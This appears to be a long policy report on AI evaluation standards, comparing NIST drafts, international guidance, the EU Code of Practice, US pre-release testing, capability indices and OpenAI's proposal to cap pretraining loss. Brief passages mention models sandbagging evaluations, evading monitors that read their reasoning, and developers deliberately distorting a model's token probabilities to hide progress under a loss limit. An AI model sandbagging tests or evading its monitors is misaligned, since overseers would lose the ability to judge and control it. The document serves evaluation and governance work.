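The US centre at NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at developers, businesses that deploy models and outside testing organisations. Comments closed on 31 March. The Network was still citing the initial draft in July, and NIST's list of the centre's news shows no final version as of early December.

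Under the draft, testers first define an objective and select benchmarks, then design, run and debug the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. The protocol should aim for comparability, realistic conditions, reasonable cost and good performance from the model. These aims conflict. Tuning the prompt for each model improves performance but makes the models harder to compare, and realistic tools make a test more expensive. The draft lets testers decide how to weigh these aims, so two testers can follow it and still run quite different tests.

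Testers, for example, are left to weigh the number of attempts at each task against cost. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead. They use five runs per task. If an attempt costs $10, one run of a 285-task hacking test costs $2,850 and five runs cost $14,250. A government can afford that, but a small non-profit testing many models may not be able to.

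The draft is more specific about reporting. Testers should quantify the uncertainty in their scores, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. Item-level results would let outsiders compare two models task by task. The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. The Princeton group would go further and treat transcripts as a precondition for any serious safety evaluation of agents. When it checked transcripts from τ-bench, the simulated customer service test, the most common violation it found was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores didn't show.

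The same researchers want reports to state whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to an employee who reviews its output but unacceptable if it works alone. They also warn that faulty answer keys especially distort measurements of how well an agent predicts its own mistakes. An agent that solves a task correctly and is confident in its answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

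NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, but some organisations released their own. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group, 18 civil society organisations asked NIST to write civil rights principles into the guidance as explicit requirements and to encourage benchmarks for particular fields, such as housing and lending. A lender's regulator would learn little about discrimination from even a well-run general knowledge test. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which sets out the coalition's position, otherwise welcomes the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

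In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons points out that insurers, certifiers and regulators increasingly use evaluation results, and asks NIST to address testing for certification. A voluntary guide can become binding if a contract or insurance policy requires it. Letting testers choose their own balance of cost and rigour works well for research, but less well when a company needs a particular score to get a certificate, because the company will prefer whichever permitted protocol produces that score.

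### What the Network agreed on, and what it left out

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed guidance that builds on NIST's draft. The guidance advises outside testers, who face no penalty for ignoring it.

The guidance's firmest rules require consistent grading and keeping the final test items out of tuning. Testers should also record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the scoring rules. They should keep complete logs of both the tested model and any LLM judge, and document whether safeguards were on. They should note each change they make to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

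With records like these, someone could find out why two organisations reported 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark, but not what either would have scored with the other's settings. A bank supervisor can put another bank's loss estimate into the Basel formula and recalculate a capital ratio in seconds, but an AI tester who wants to know the effect of another prompt usually has to run the test again.

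The guidance leaves most quantities open. Testers should balance the number of items and runs against their budget, and may express uncertainty as standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (a Bayesian equivalent). A reader who sees "80% ± 2" needs to know which measure was used, because the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84% if the 2 is a standard error, but from 78% to 82% if it is half the width of the interval. The Network also considers it an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice.

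The larger limitation is the scope. The guidance covers existing tests with automatic grading, mostly of capability. It excludes:

- agent tests, in which the model uses tools over many steps
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something
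- tests that need experts to judge whether a model performs at a professional level
- open-world evaluations, an emerging kind of test
- the design of new tests and the interpretation of results

Regulators need several kinds of tests. A government worried about hacking needs agent tests, because a quiz can't show whether a model can break into a network. It also needs red-teaming to learn whether criminals could get around a model's safeguards, and propensity tests to learn whether an agent might attack a network without being asked. For biological weapons, the crucial question is whether a novice with the model gets further than a novice with a search engine, which an uplift study measures.

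For a regulator, the most serious gap may be that the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. Suppose two institutes follow the guidance exactly and both report that a model solves 48% of a set of hacking tasks. One government could still conclude that the model needs extra safeguards and the other that it doesn't, and the guidance wouldn't help them settle the disagreement.

The Network started with a narrow scope because its members expect new testing organisations to begin with automated evaluations, and because many of the recommended practices, such as keeping full logs, also work for agents. For problems specific to agents, the guidance refers readers to NIST's draft and to work by METR and the Princeton group, among others.

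The US centre has begun to address uplift, and NIST is taking comments on its draft, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. Common practice would be valuable because uplift studies are small and expensive. Suppose 12 of 40 novices complete a laboratory planning task with a model's help, compared with 6 of 40 who use only a search engine. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is about 9 points, so chance could explain it. Testers in another country might recruit people who are better at using AI, or give the comparison group a search engine with built-in AI summaries, and find a different uplift for the same model.

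### Tests built for each organisation

Unlike a shared benchmark protocol, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), numbered AI 200-2, describes how an organisation can build an assessment around its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The name plays on "decathlon" because a system goes through a series of events, each of which produces data on something the organisation wants to measure.

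According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the method has four stages. An organisation states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, defines and builds the measurements, applies them, and then combines and scrutinises the results. A hospital might test whether an AI assistant leaves allergies out of patient summaries, while an airline might test whether the same assistant promises refunds that its policy doesn't allow. Each would learn more from its own test than from the assistant's score on a public benchmark.

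ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates private standards work in the United States. The framework is voluntary, and comments closed on 6 October. It gives buyers a sensible way to decide whether a system suits a job. But if the hospital reports 92% and the airline 85% for the same system, the figures are not comparable, because the two organisations measured different things.

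Banks tailor their internal models too, but they all estimate the same quantities and put them into the same formula. The TEVV-Athlon draft specifies the steps for designing an assessment but doesn't specify a common quantity for all organisations to estimate. A regulator who accepted these assessments as evidence would have to judge each one separately.

### International and European standards

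A formal standard could in principle settle more than a guide, because it defines what an organisation must do to claim that it conforms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42. Their 42119 series covers AI testing. Part 2, published in 2025, is an overview of how to test AI systems that adapts general software testing methods to AI. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Further parts, including one on red-teaming, were being developed that year.

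Such a standard can direct a tester to plan a test, choose suitable methods and document the outcome. It is too general to set a token budget for hacking tests, and any figure it set would soon be out of date. In UK AISI's experience, a budget that made no difference to 2025 models held back 2026 models.

NIST is trying to speed up the process with "zero drafts", which it prepares with public input and then gives to the standards bodies. NIST (2025) released an outline for one on AI testing, designed to fit around existing and future ISO/IEC standards and help people choose a suitable approach for a particular system. A second zero draft, on documentation, has advanced further. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out templates for describing datasets and models. NIST will revise the draft and then send it to the US committee that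 takes part in SC 42. If that committee proposes it and SC 42 accepts it, the usual negotiations over an international standard will begin, with NIST as one of many participants.

The documentation draft explains that nobody has to adopt a voluntary standard, but an organisation that claims to conform must do everything marked "shall". This gives regulators and customers something definite to ask for. For example, a contract could require conforming documentation, and the customer could check whether the developer had delivered it.

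However, the draft covers only datasets and the model itself, meaning its architecture and parameters. It leaves out whole AI systems, because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. It also leaves out filters that check a model's output. Two products built on one model can have very different safety scores if only one has such a filter, and evaluation scores for agents depend heavily on the scaffold. Documenting only the model would therefore miss some of the main reasons scores differ. Singapore's institute has written separately about testing systems rather than models, covering realistic test environments and combining rule-based, AI and human grading.

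European standards can have more legal weight. At the European Commission's request, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Once the Commission formally lists such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The two bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The standards are mostly for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The EU relies on a code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models.

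### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Lawmakers wrote this duty before such protocols existed for most of the risks involved. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the duty. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

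Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have both external and internal validity. Internal validity means that the result is correct for the test conditions and not a product of poor method. The Code uses "reproducible" much as computer scientists do, so a developer can meet that requirement even if an outside tester with a different scaffold would get a score 15 points lower. The requirement helps prevent careless work, but it doesn't make two developers' scores comparable.

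Developers must also use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the risk of underestimating a model, including the risk that it sandbags (deliberately performs worse than it can). The Code mentions scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing power as possible methods. The effort should at least match what realistic attackers could manage and suit how people are expected to use the model.

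This is much stricter than the Network's guidance, under which testers elicit only as much as their purpose requires. It should discourage developers from running a dangerous-capability test overnight on default settings. But the state of the art changes, so the same legal duty can produce different scores in different years. A developer that tested hacking ability with 2.5 million tokens per attempt in 2025 may have done all that was expected. A year later, when results had been published for budgets of 50 million, the same test would look inadequate. A regulator who compared scores from the two years would partly be measuring progress in elicitation.

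Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model too. They can skip this step if they searched early and found nobody suitable, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

#### A legal rule that compares two models

The second exception depends directly on evaluation scores. The company must know the reference model in enough detail and have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable, so the reference will usually be one of the company's own earlier models. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would raise the risk. Finally, none of the new model's scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks may exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error.

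The comparison is easier than most that a regulator would like to make, because one company can run both models with the same items, scaffold and budget. Many errors then affect both scores and largely cancel out. It doesn't matter whether another company would have got the same scores.

Chance still matters a great deal because a model must meet the rule on every benchmark. Suppose the company compares a new model with an equally capable reference model on five benchmarks. On each, the new model has about a 50% chance of scoring higher by luck. If the results are independent and the rule allows no margin of error, the new model will pass all five only about 3% of the time.

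Allowing a margin lets most equally capable models pass, but it also lets some more capable models pass. When both models answer the same 200 items on each benchmark and solve about half of them, Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 points, for the difference between their scores. (If each model answered different items, it would be about 5 points.) With a margin of two standard errors, or 7 points, an equally capable model passes all five benchmarks 89% of the time, and a model that is truly 3.5 points better on every benchmark passes 42% of the time. The table below would look quite different for larger benchmarks.

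| Margin allowed on each benchmark | Equally capable model passes | Model 3.5 points better passes | Model 7 points better passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3.5 points | 42% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 7 points | 89% | 42% | 3% |

The Code doesn't put a number on "negligible". Under a strict reading, almost every new model would need outside evaluators, while a generous reading would exempt some models that are clearly more capable. Larger benchmarks would help, since four times as many items would halve all the point values in the table.

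The exception also rewards weak elicitation. A company that tests the new model with prompts tuned for the old one may find no improvement, and it then avoids the independent evaluators most likely to notice the mistake. The company must consider known differences between the models, which gives some protection, but it makes that judgement itself.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the Act nor the Code prescribes a testing protocol, so in a dispute, experts on both sides would probably argue more about whether the company's methods were good enough than about whether a particular score was right.

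### Testing before release in the United States

The United States has no comparable law on how developers must evaluate their models. The US centre tests models under voluntary agreements. According to NIST (2026), these agreements give the centre access to models before and after release and waive the developer's terms of service so that its staff may try to jailbreak them. The centre shares its results confidentially to help improve safeguards and testing methods. Separate agreements with organisations such as METR, Scale AI and RAND give it access to private benchmarks and let it share its improved versions of them.

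Developers are probably more willing to cooperate if the results stay confidential. But a foreign government can't compare its own scores with results it never sees, and researchers can't check whether the centre used the same protocol for two companies.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

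As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs, how much elicitation it does or what result would lead it to delay a model. Some secrecy is reasonable, because published hacking tasks can end up in training data. But the government could publish its statistical methods, token budgets and rules for combining results without revealing any tasks.

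The 30-day limit also affects what testers can find. A month is enough to run existing benchmarks several times, but an uplift study that requires recruiting and training volunteers would be hard to finish in that time. If the developer supplies an early version, the scores may not apply to the version it releases.

The US centre's mandate could complicate international agreement on testing. NIST says the centre's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre also represents the United States in discussions of shared testing methods. Even if its technical work is excellent, other governments may wonder whether a proposed protocol was chosen only because it measures best or also because it suits American companies.

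### What testers have to report

Testers who can't agree on a protocol can still describe the ones they use. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Developers who follow it should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a comparison group performed, and how they interpreted the results. The last item includes details that the Network's guidance omits. A company should explain what result would have changed its mind about a model's risk, which makes it harder to dismiss a high score after the fact.

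The EvalEval coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, works on how benchmark results in general are reported. One approach is to trace each published score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on "MATH" refers to a 500-problem version that Artificial Analysis ran. Software can then flag missing prompts and settings, and distinguish developers' own scores from those produced by outsiders.

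Both efforts are voluntary, and reporting is still poor. Only about 2% of the published MMLU-Pro results mentioned earlier came with the minimum information needed to reproduce them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, assessed seven developers for its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. One of its expert reviewers complained that companies usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk.

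Full disclosure has risks. Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results that help a customer choose a model can also help someone misuse it. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while keeping material such as jailbreaks and weapons datasets secret. This approach would work well for comparing protocols, since token budgets and statistical methods are rarely dangerous to publish.

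### Would these texts have helped in 2024?

When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 in 2024, their scores on the school maths benchmark differed by up to 6.5 points because they parsed answers differently and used different token limits. They would probably have caught this if they had followed the Network's newer guidance, which tells testers to start with small trial runs, read the records of failed attempts and compare early results with the developer's. Meta had reported 96.8% on this benchmark, so Singapore would have had good reason to investigate its 89.9% even without seeing the other institutes' scores.

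Differences in prompting caused the larger gap, 9.4 points on the reading benchmark. The texts would have affected the institutes' documentation more than their scores. All three could have documented and justified their prompts, published their settings, and still reported the same scores. The Network's guidance would allow both the American team's improved prompts and the British team's basic instructions, depending on the purpose of the test. The EU Code would have favoured the American approach, but only for a developer assessing a serious risk, and it would not have specified which prompt the other two teams should use.

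The published margins of error would have been just as misleading. NIST's draft and the Network's guidance both call for a measure of uncertainty, and the British and American institutes gave one, but it covered only chance error within one protocol. An institute working alone can run sensitivity analyses, as NIST's draft suggests, by trying several prompts and reporting how much its score changes. But this doesn't show how far its score would be from another institute's.

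## Measures meant to work across developers

Regulators could try to avoid comparing different testers' scores. One tester could examine every company's models, or a statistician could combine many test results into a single index. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring how well a model predicts text, which requires no test tasks.

### One tester for every model

Artificial Analysis, METR and the US centre each run their own tests on models from several companies. For example, the US centre tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same hacking benchmark, with the same scaffold and token budget.

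Having one institute test both models can make a comparison much more precise. In the earlier hypothetical example, an institute's score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the institutes' long-run averages differed with a standard deviation of 4 points. If two institutes each test one model, the gap between the models' scores has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16 + 9 + 16), or about 7.1 points. If one institute tests both, its bias cancels out and the standard deviation falls to √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 points. Averaging nine runs of each model reduces these figures to about 5.8 and 1.4 points.

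The bias cancels only if it affects both models equally. A prompt or scaffold that suits one company's model will give that model the same misleading lead every time the tester uses it. The US centre tested both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, yet which model scored higher depended on whether GLM-5.2 got its developer's recommended prompt.

Mistakes are also harder to notice when there is only one tester. Singapore's institute found the fault in its maths test in 2024 because the British and American institutes had tested the same model and got higher scores. A second institute could provide this check by repeating only a sample of the tests, perhaps one model in five.

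Testers don't have equal access to every model. They can run a downloadable model on their own computers, which keeps their test items secret, and retrain it to remove its refusals. A closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer could see the items. American companies have let the US centre test models before release and without safeguards. A foreign company with a closed model might not allow this, and its model would then refuse more of the hacking tasks and seem less capable.

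The tester may also have an interest in the result. The US centre's tasks include protecting American companies from foreign regulation, and it has concluded in its reports that Chinese models trail American ones. Those conclusions may well be right, but a Chinese regulator would hardly accept the centre as sole judge, any more than Washington would accept a Chinese institute. Private testers may need a developer's goodwill to get early access, or may sell services to the companies they rank.

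Even a trusted tester has to keep replacing its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A tester that introduces harder tasks may be unable to run older models on them, because developers withdraw old models. It then needs a way to compare models that took different tests.

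### Combining many tests into one index

Exam boards also have to compare pupils who sat different papers in different years. Many use item response theory, the family of statistical models behind NIST's formula. The formula is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty, where *p* is the chance of success. That chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 1 higher and 27% when it is 1 lower.

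Suppose model A took only test 1, model B took only test 2, and model C took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all items within a test are equally difficult.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | – |
| Model B | – | 62% |
| Model C | 50% | 27% |

The scale has no natural zero, so the statistician can set C's ability to 0. C solved half of test 1, so that test has a difficulty of 0. C solved 27% of test 2, so that test has a difficulty of 1. A's 73% on test 1 then gives it an ability of 1, and B's 62% on test 2 gives it an ability of 1.5. B ranks above A despite its lower score because it took a harder test. The formula also predicts that A would solve 50% of test 2 and B would solve 82% of test 1, which a tester could check.

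The comparison of A with B depends on C's results. Suppose a better scaffold would have raised C's score on test 2 by 11 points, to 38%. The difficulty of test 2 would then be 0.5 instead of 1, and B's ability would be 1, the same as A's. An error of that size in testing C is therefore enough to create B's lead, and Epoch AI has seen a change of scaffold move a score by that much.

Chance errors add up too, because the comparison uses four scores. With 100 items in each test, the gap of 0.5 between A and B has a standard error of about 0.43, so it could easily be luck. If A and B had taken the same test, the standard error would have been about 0.3. If many models had taken both tests, the link would add less error.

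### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind for AI is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The method can place a model on the scale using results from only some of the benchmarks, according to the online reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

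Epoch AI publishes an interval with most scores. In its December 2025 list, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). Their intervals overlap, so the index didn't clearly show which model was stronger. Intervals are often wider for older models. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6).

Those intervals can't account for every error in the original scores. If many models had memorised a benchmark's answers, the benchmark would look easier than it is, and the ability estimate for a model that hadn't seen the answers would be too low. An index that uses results from several testers is also affected by differences in their prompts, scaffolds and budgets. These errors may partly cancel out across dozens of benchmarks, but not if they all favour the same company.

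Missing results can also bias the estimates. In the example, suppose A had scored 35% on test 2 and its developer had not published the result. The formula would still predict 50%, and A's estimated ability would stay at 1. Item response theory copes well with gaps unrelated to how a model performed, but developers choose which results to publish, so the gaps may depend on the scores.

A single index also works only if one number can describe a model's ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 90% on hard science questions, matching its developer's figure, but was far behind GPT-5.5 at hacking. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would learn more from an index built only from hacking tests, though using fewer benchmarks would make the error larger.

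The meaning of distances on the scale is also unclear. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark results can put models in roughly the right order without showing how much better one is than another. A small gain in score might reflect a huge gain in practical ability, or the reverse. This affects claims about the speed of progress more than rankings. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizons show a speed-up of 40% in October 2024. Both measures show that progress accelerated, but they would give a government quite different estimates of how much.

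Companies can also build their own versions. Anthropic's covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to *Epoch AI*, another page on the same reference site, the two datasets overlap so little that Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The second relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage.

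*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. A tester gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which is about 2.2 in this example.

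OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He sees modern AI as mainly the result of training ever better text predictors, with other techniques putting that intelligence to use. On this view, a measure of prediction tracks the source of new abilities, including ones that nobody has written a test for yet.

The essay came with OpenAI's own loss figures, which companies normally keep secret. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token an average probability of 37% (geometric mean), and a loss of 0.8 means 45%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, or an average probability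 of about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

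The measure is attractive for comparing developers because it needs no scaffold, LLM judge or token budget, and nobody has to get the model to try. Refusals can't lower the score, because the model isn't answering requests. With enough text, the random error becomes very small, although OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a little (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

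Loss may also be a better guide than the computing power used in training. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers it because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of its strongest, with less than 10^26 operations. That is far less than outsiders had estimated, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

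### What OpenAI's figures showed

Two days after the essay, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's data. In it, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

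OpenAI measured all its models on the same text from its own codebase, so this finding doesn't require a comparison between companies. It could still be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that newer models train more on code, so they might have improved more at predicting code than at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

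METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed the data and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits in many schemes for slowing AI development. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that without shared rules a cautious company falls behind, and said that OpenAI had hurt its competitive position by pausing some training in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

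### Different texts and different tokens

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool and the OpenAI essay a valuable contribution, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

The two companies' curves don't share a common scale, because each company measures loss on its own data and some text is easier to predict. Computer code, for example, contains many repeated phrases and predictable brackets, so a company with tidy code could report a lower loss than a rival with an equally good model. Faisal reports that, for this reason, Kaplan says outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels.

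The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 48-character sentence equally well, and the negative log probabilities add up to 12 for each. If one model splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. If the limit were 0.8, only the second model would cross it, because its loss is below 0.8. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.25 for both.

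The token problem also affects the slopes of the curves. If the sum falls to 9 for both models, the loss falls by 0.25 for one and 0.19 for the other, although each has improved by 25%. METR's factor of seven avoids this problem because it compares OpenAI's recent rate with its earlier rate in the same units.

A shared text could make the levels comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could easily put together one dataset for all the leading companies. An experiment with downloadable models supports this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the base models behind 19 reasoning models on the same texts, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted the results for differences in tokens. The texts formed three mixes: web pages, code and other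 material. Results on the three agreed closely, which suggests that Ord's worry about code may not matter much. Results on individual datasets agreed less well, so a shared test should include several kinds of text.

The test would be harder to run on closed models. Companies seldom give outsiders access to a model from before reinforcement learning, so they would have to run the test themselves or give an auditor access. A company that saw the text could train its next model on it. The third party would then need new text, and because that text might be easier or harder to predict, it would have to run some models on both texts to make the results comparable. Benchmark designers have the same problem with leaked questions, but replacing text is much easier than writing hundreds of new hacking puzzles.

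### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The table combines OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's internal index scores, both as Faisal reports them, with Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
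| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov cites, so the gap equals about 11 months of progress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same index scores. Anthropic has an interest in this argument and chose most of the benchmarks in its index, but Epoch AI's public scores show nearly the same gap, and Epoch AI's intervals for the two models don't overlap.

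A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is clearly more capable on both indices. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A shared text would make GPT-4o's loss more comparable with a Claude model's, but it would not solve this problem. OpenAI's o1 would still have the same loss as GPT-4o, because the reinforcement learning that distinguishes them happens after the measurement. In measurement science terms, a shared text could improve reproducibility but not validity. A low loss is good evidence that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't show that the finished product is weak.

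Pachocki had listed this among four difficulties with the proposal, along with comparing companies, connecting loss to tests that people can act on, and not knowing how low loss can go. That is one reason the proposed limits would include other measurements. Loss is still informative. In Ivanov's data, a base model's loss and the finished model's release date together explain 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

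Ivanov used the same data to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for closed models under a limit, two years of progress would add about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov therefore thinks a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though the estimate ranges from about a third to three-quarters of the present speed. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

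Kaplan expects them to do that and considers it dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn bad behavior from flawed training tasks. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of such training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They would still support a limit on loss as part of a larger scheme, because it would slow development and give companies a first standard to improve on.

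### Raising the loss on purpose

A company that wanted to stay within a limit could make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some correct tokens.

A subtler version would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and one common symbol makes up 1% of the text. If the developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of one in a million instead of 50%, the loss rises by about 0.13, to 0.83. At OpenAI's recent pace, that increase would hide about ten months of progress, and the developer could undo the change after the test.

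An auditor who could read the training code and data would probably find such a trick. It would be harder to judge a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, because either change could affect the loss but might have good technical reasons. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also briefly retrain a model to check for hidden abilities, but that would again involve elicitation, which pretraining loss seemed to make unnecessary.

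Kaplan proposes to keep tracking loss and add three measures: the ability of the finished model, for which the ECI is a candidate; whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures for models that the public can't use. Measuring the finished model's ability would capture the difference between GPT-4o and o1. But the ECI is built from benchmark scores, so companies and auditors would again have to agree on prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

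## Setting a regulatory threshold on scores that differ between testers

A regulator who sets a limit on any of these measures needs a rule for results close to that limit, because another tester might have scored the same model on the other side of it. Police using radar guns and food-testing laboratories have the same problem, and measurement science has standard ways to handle it.

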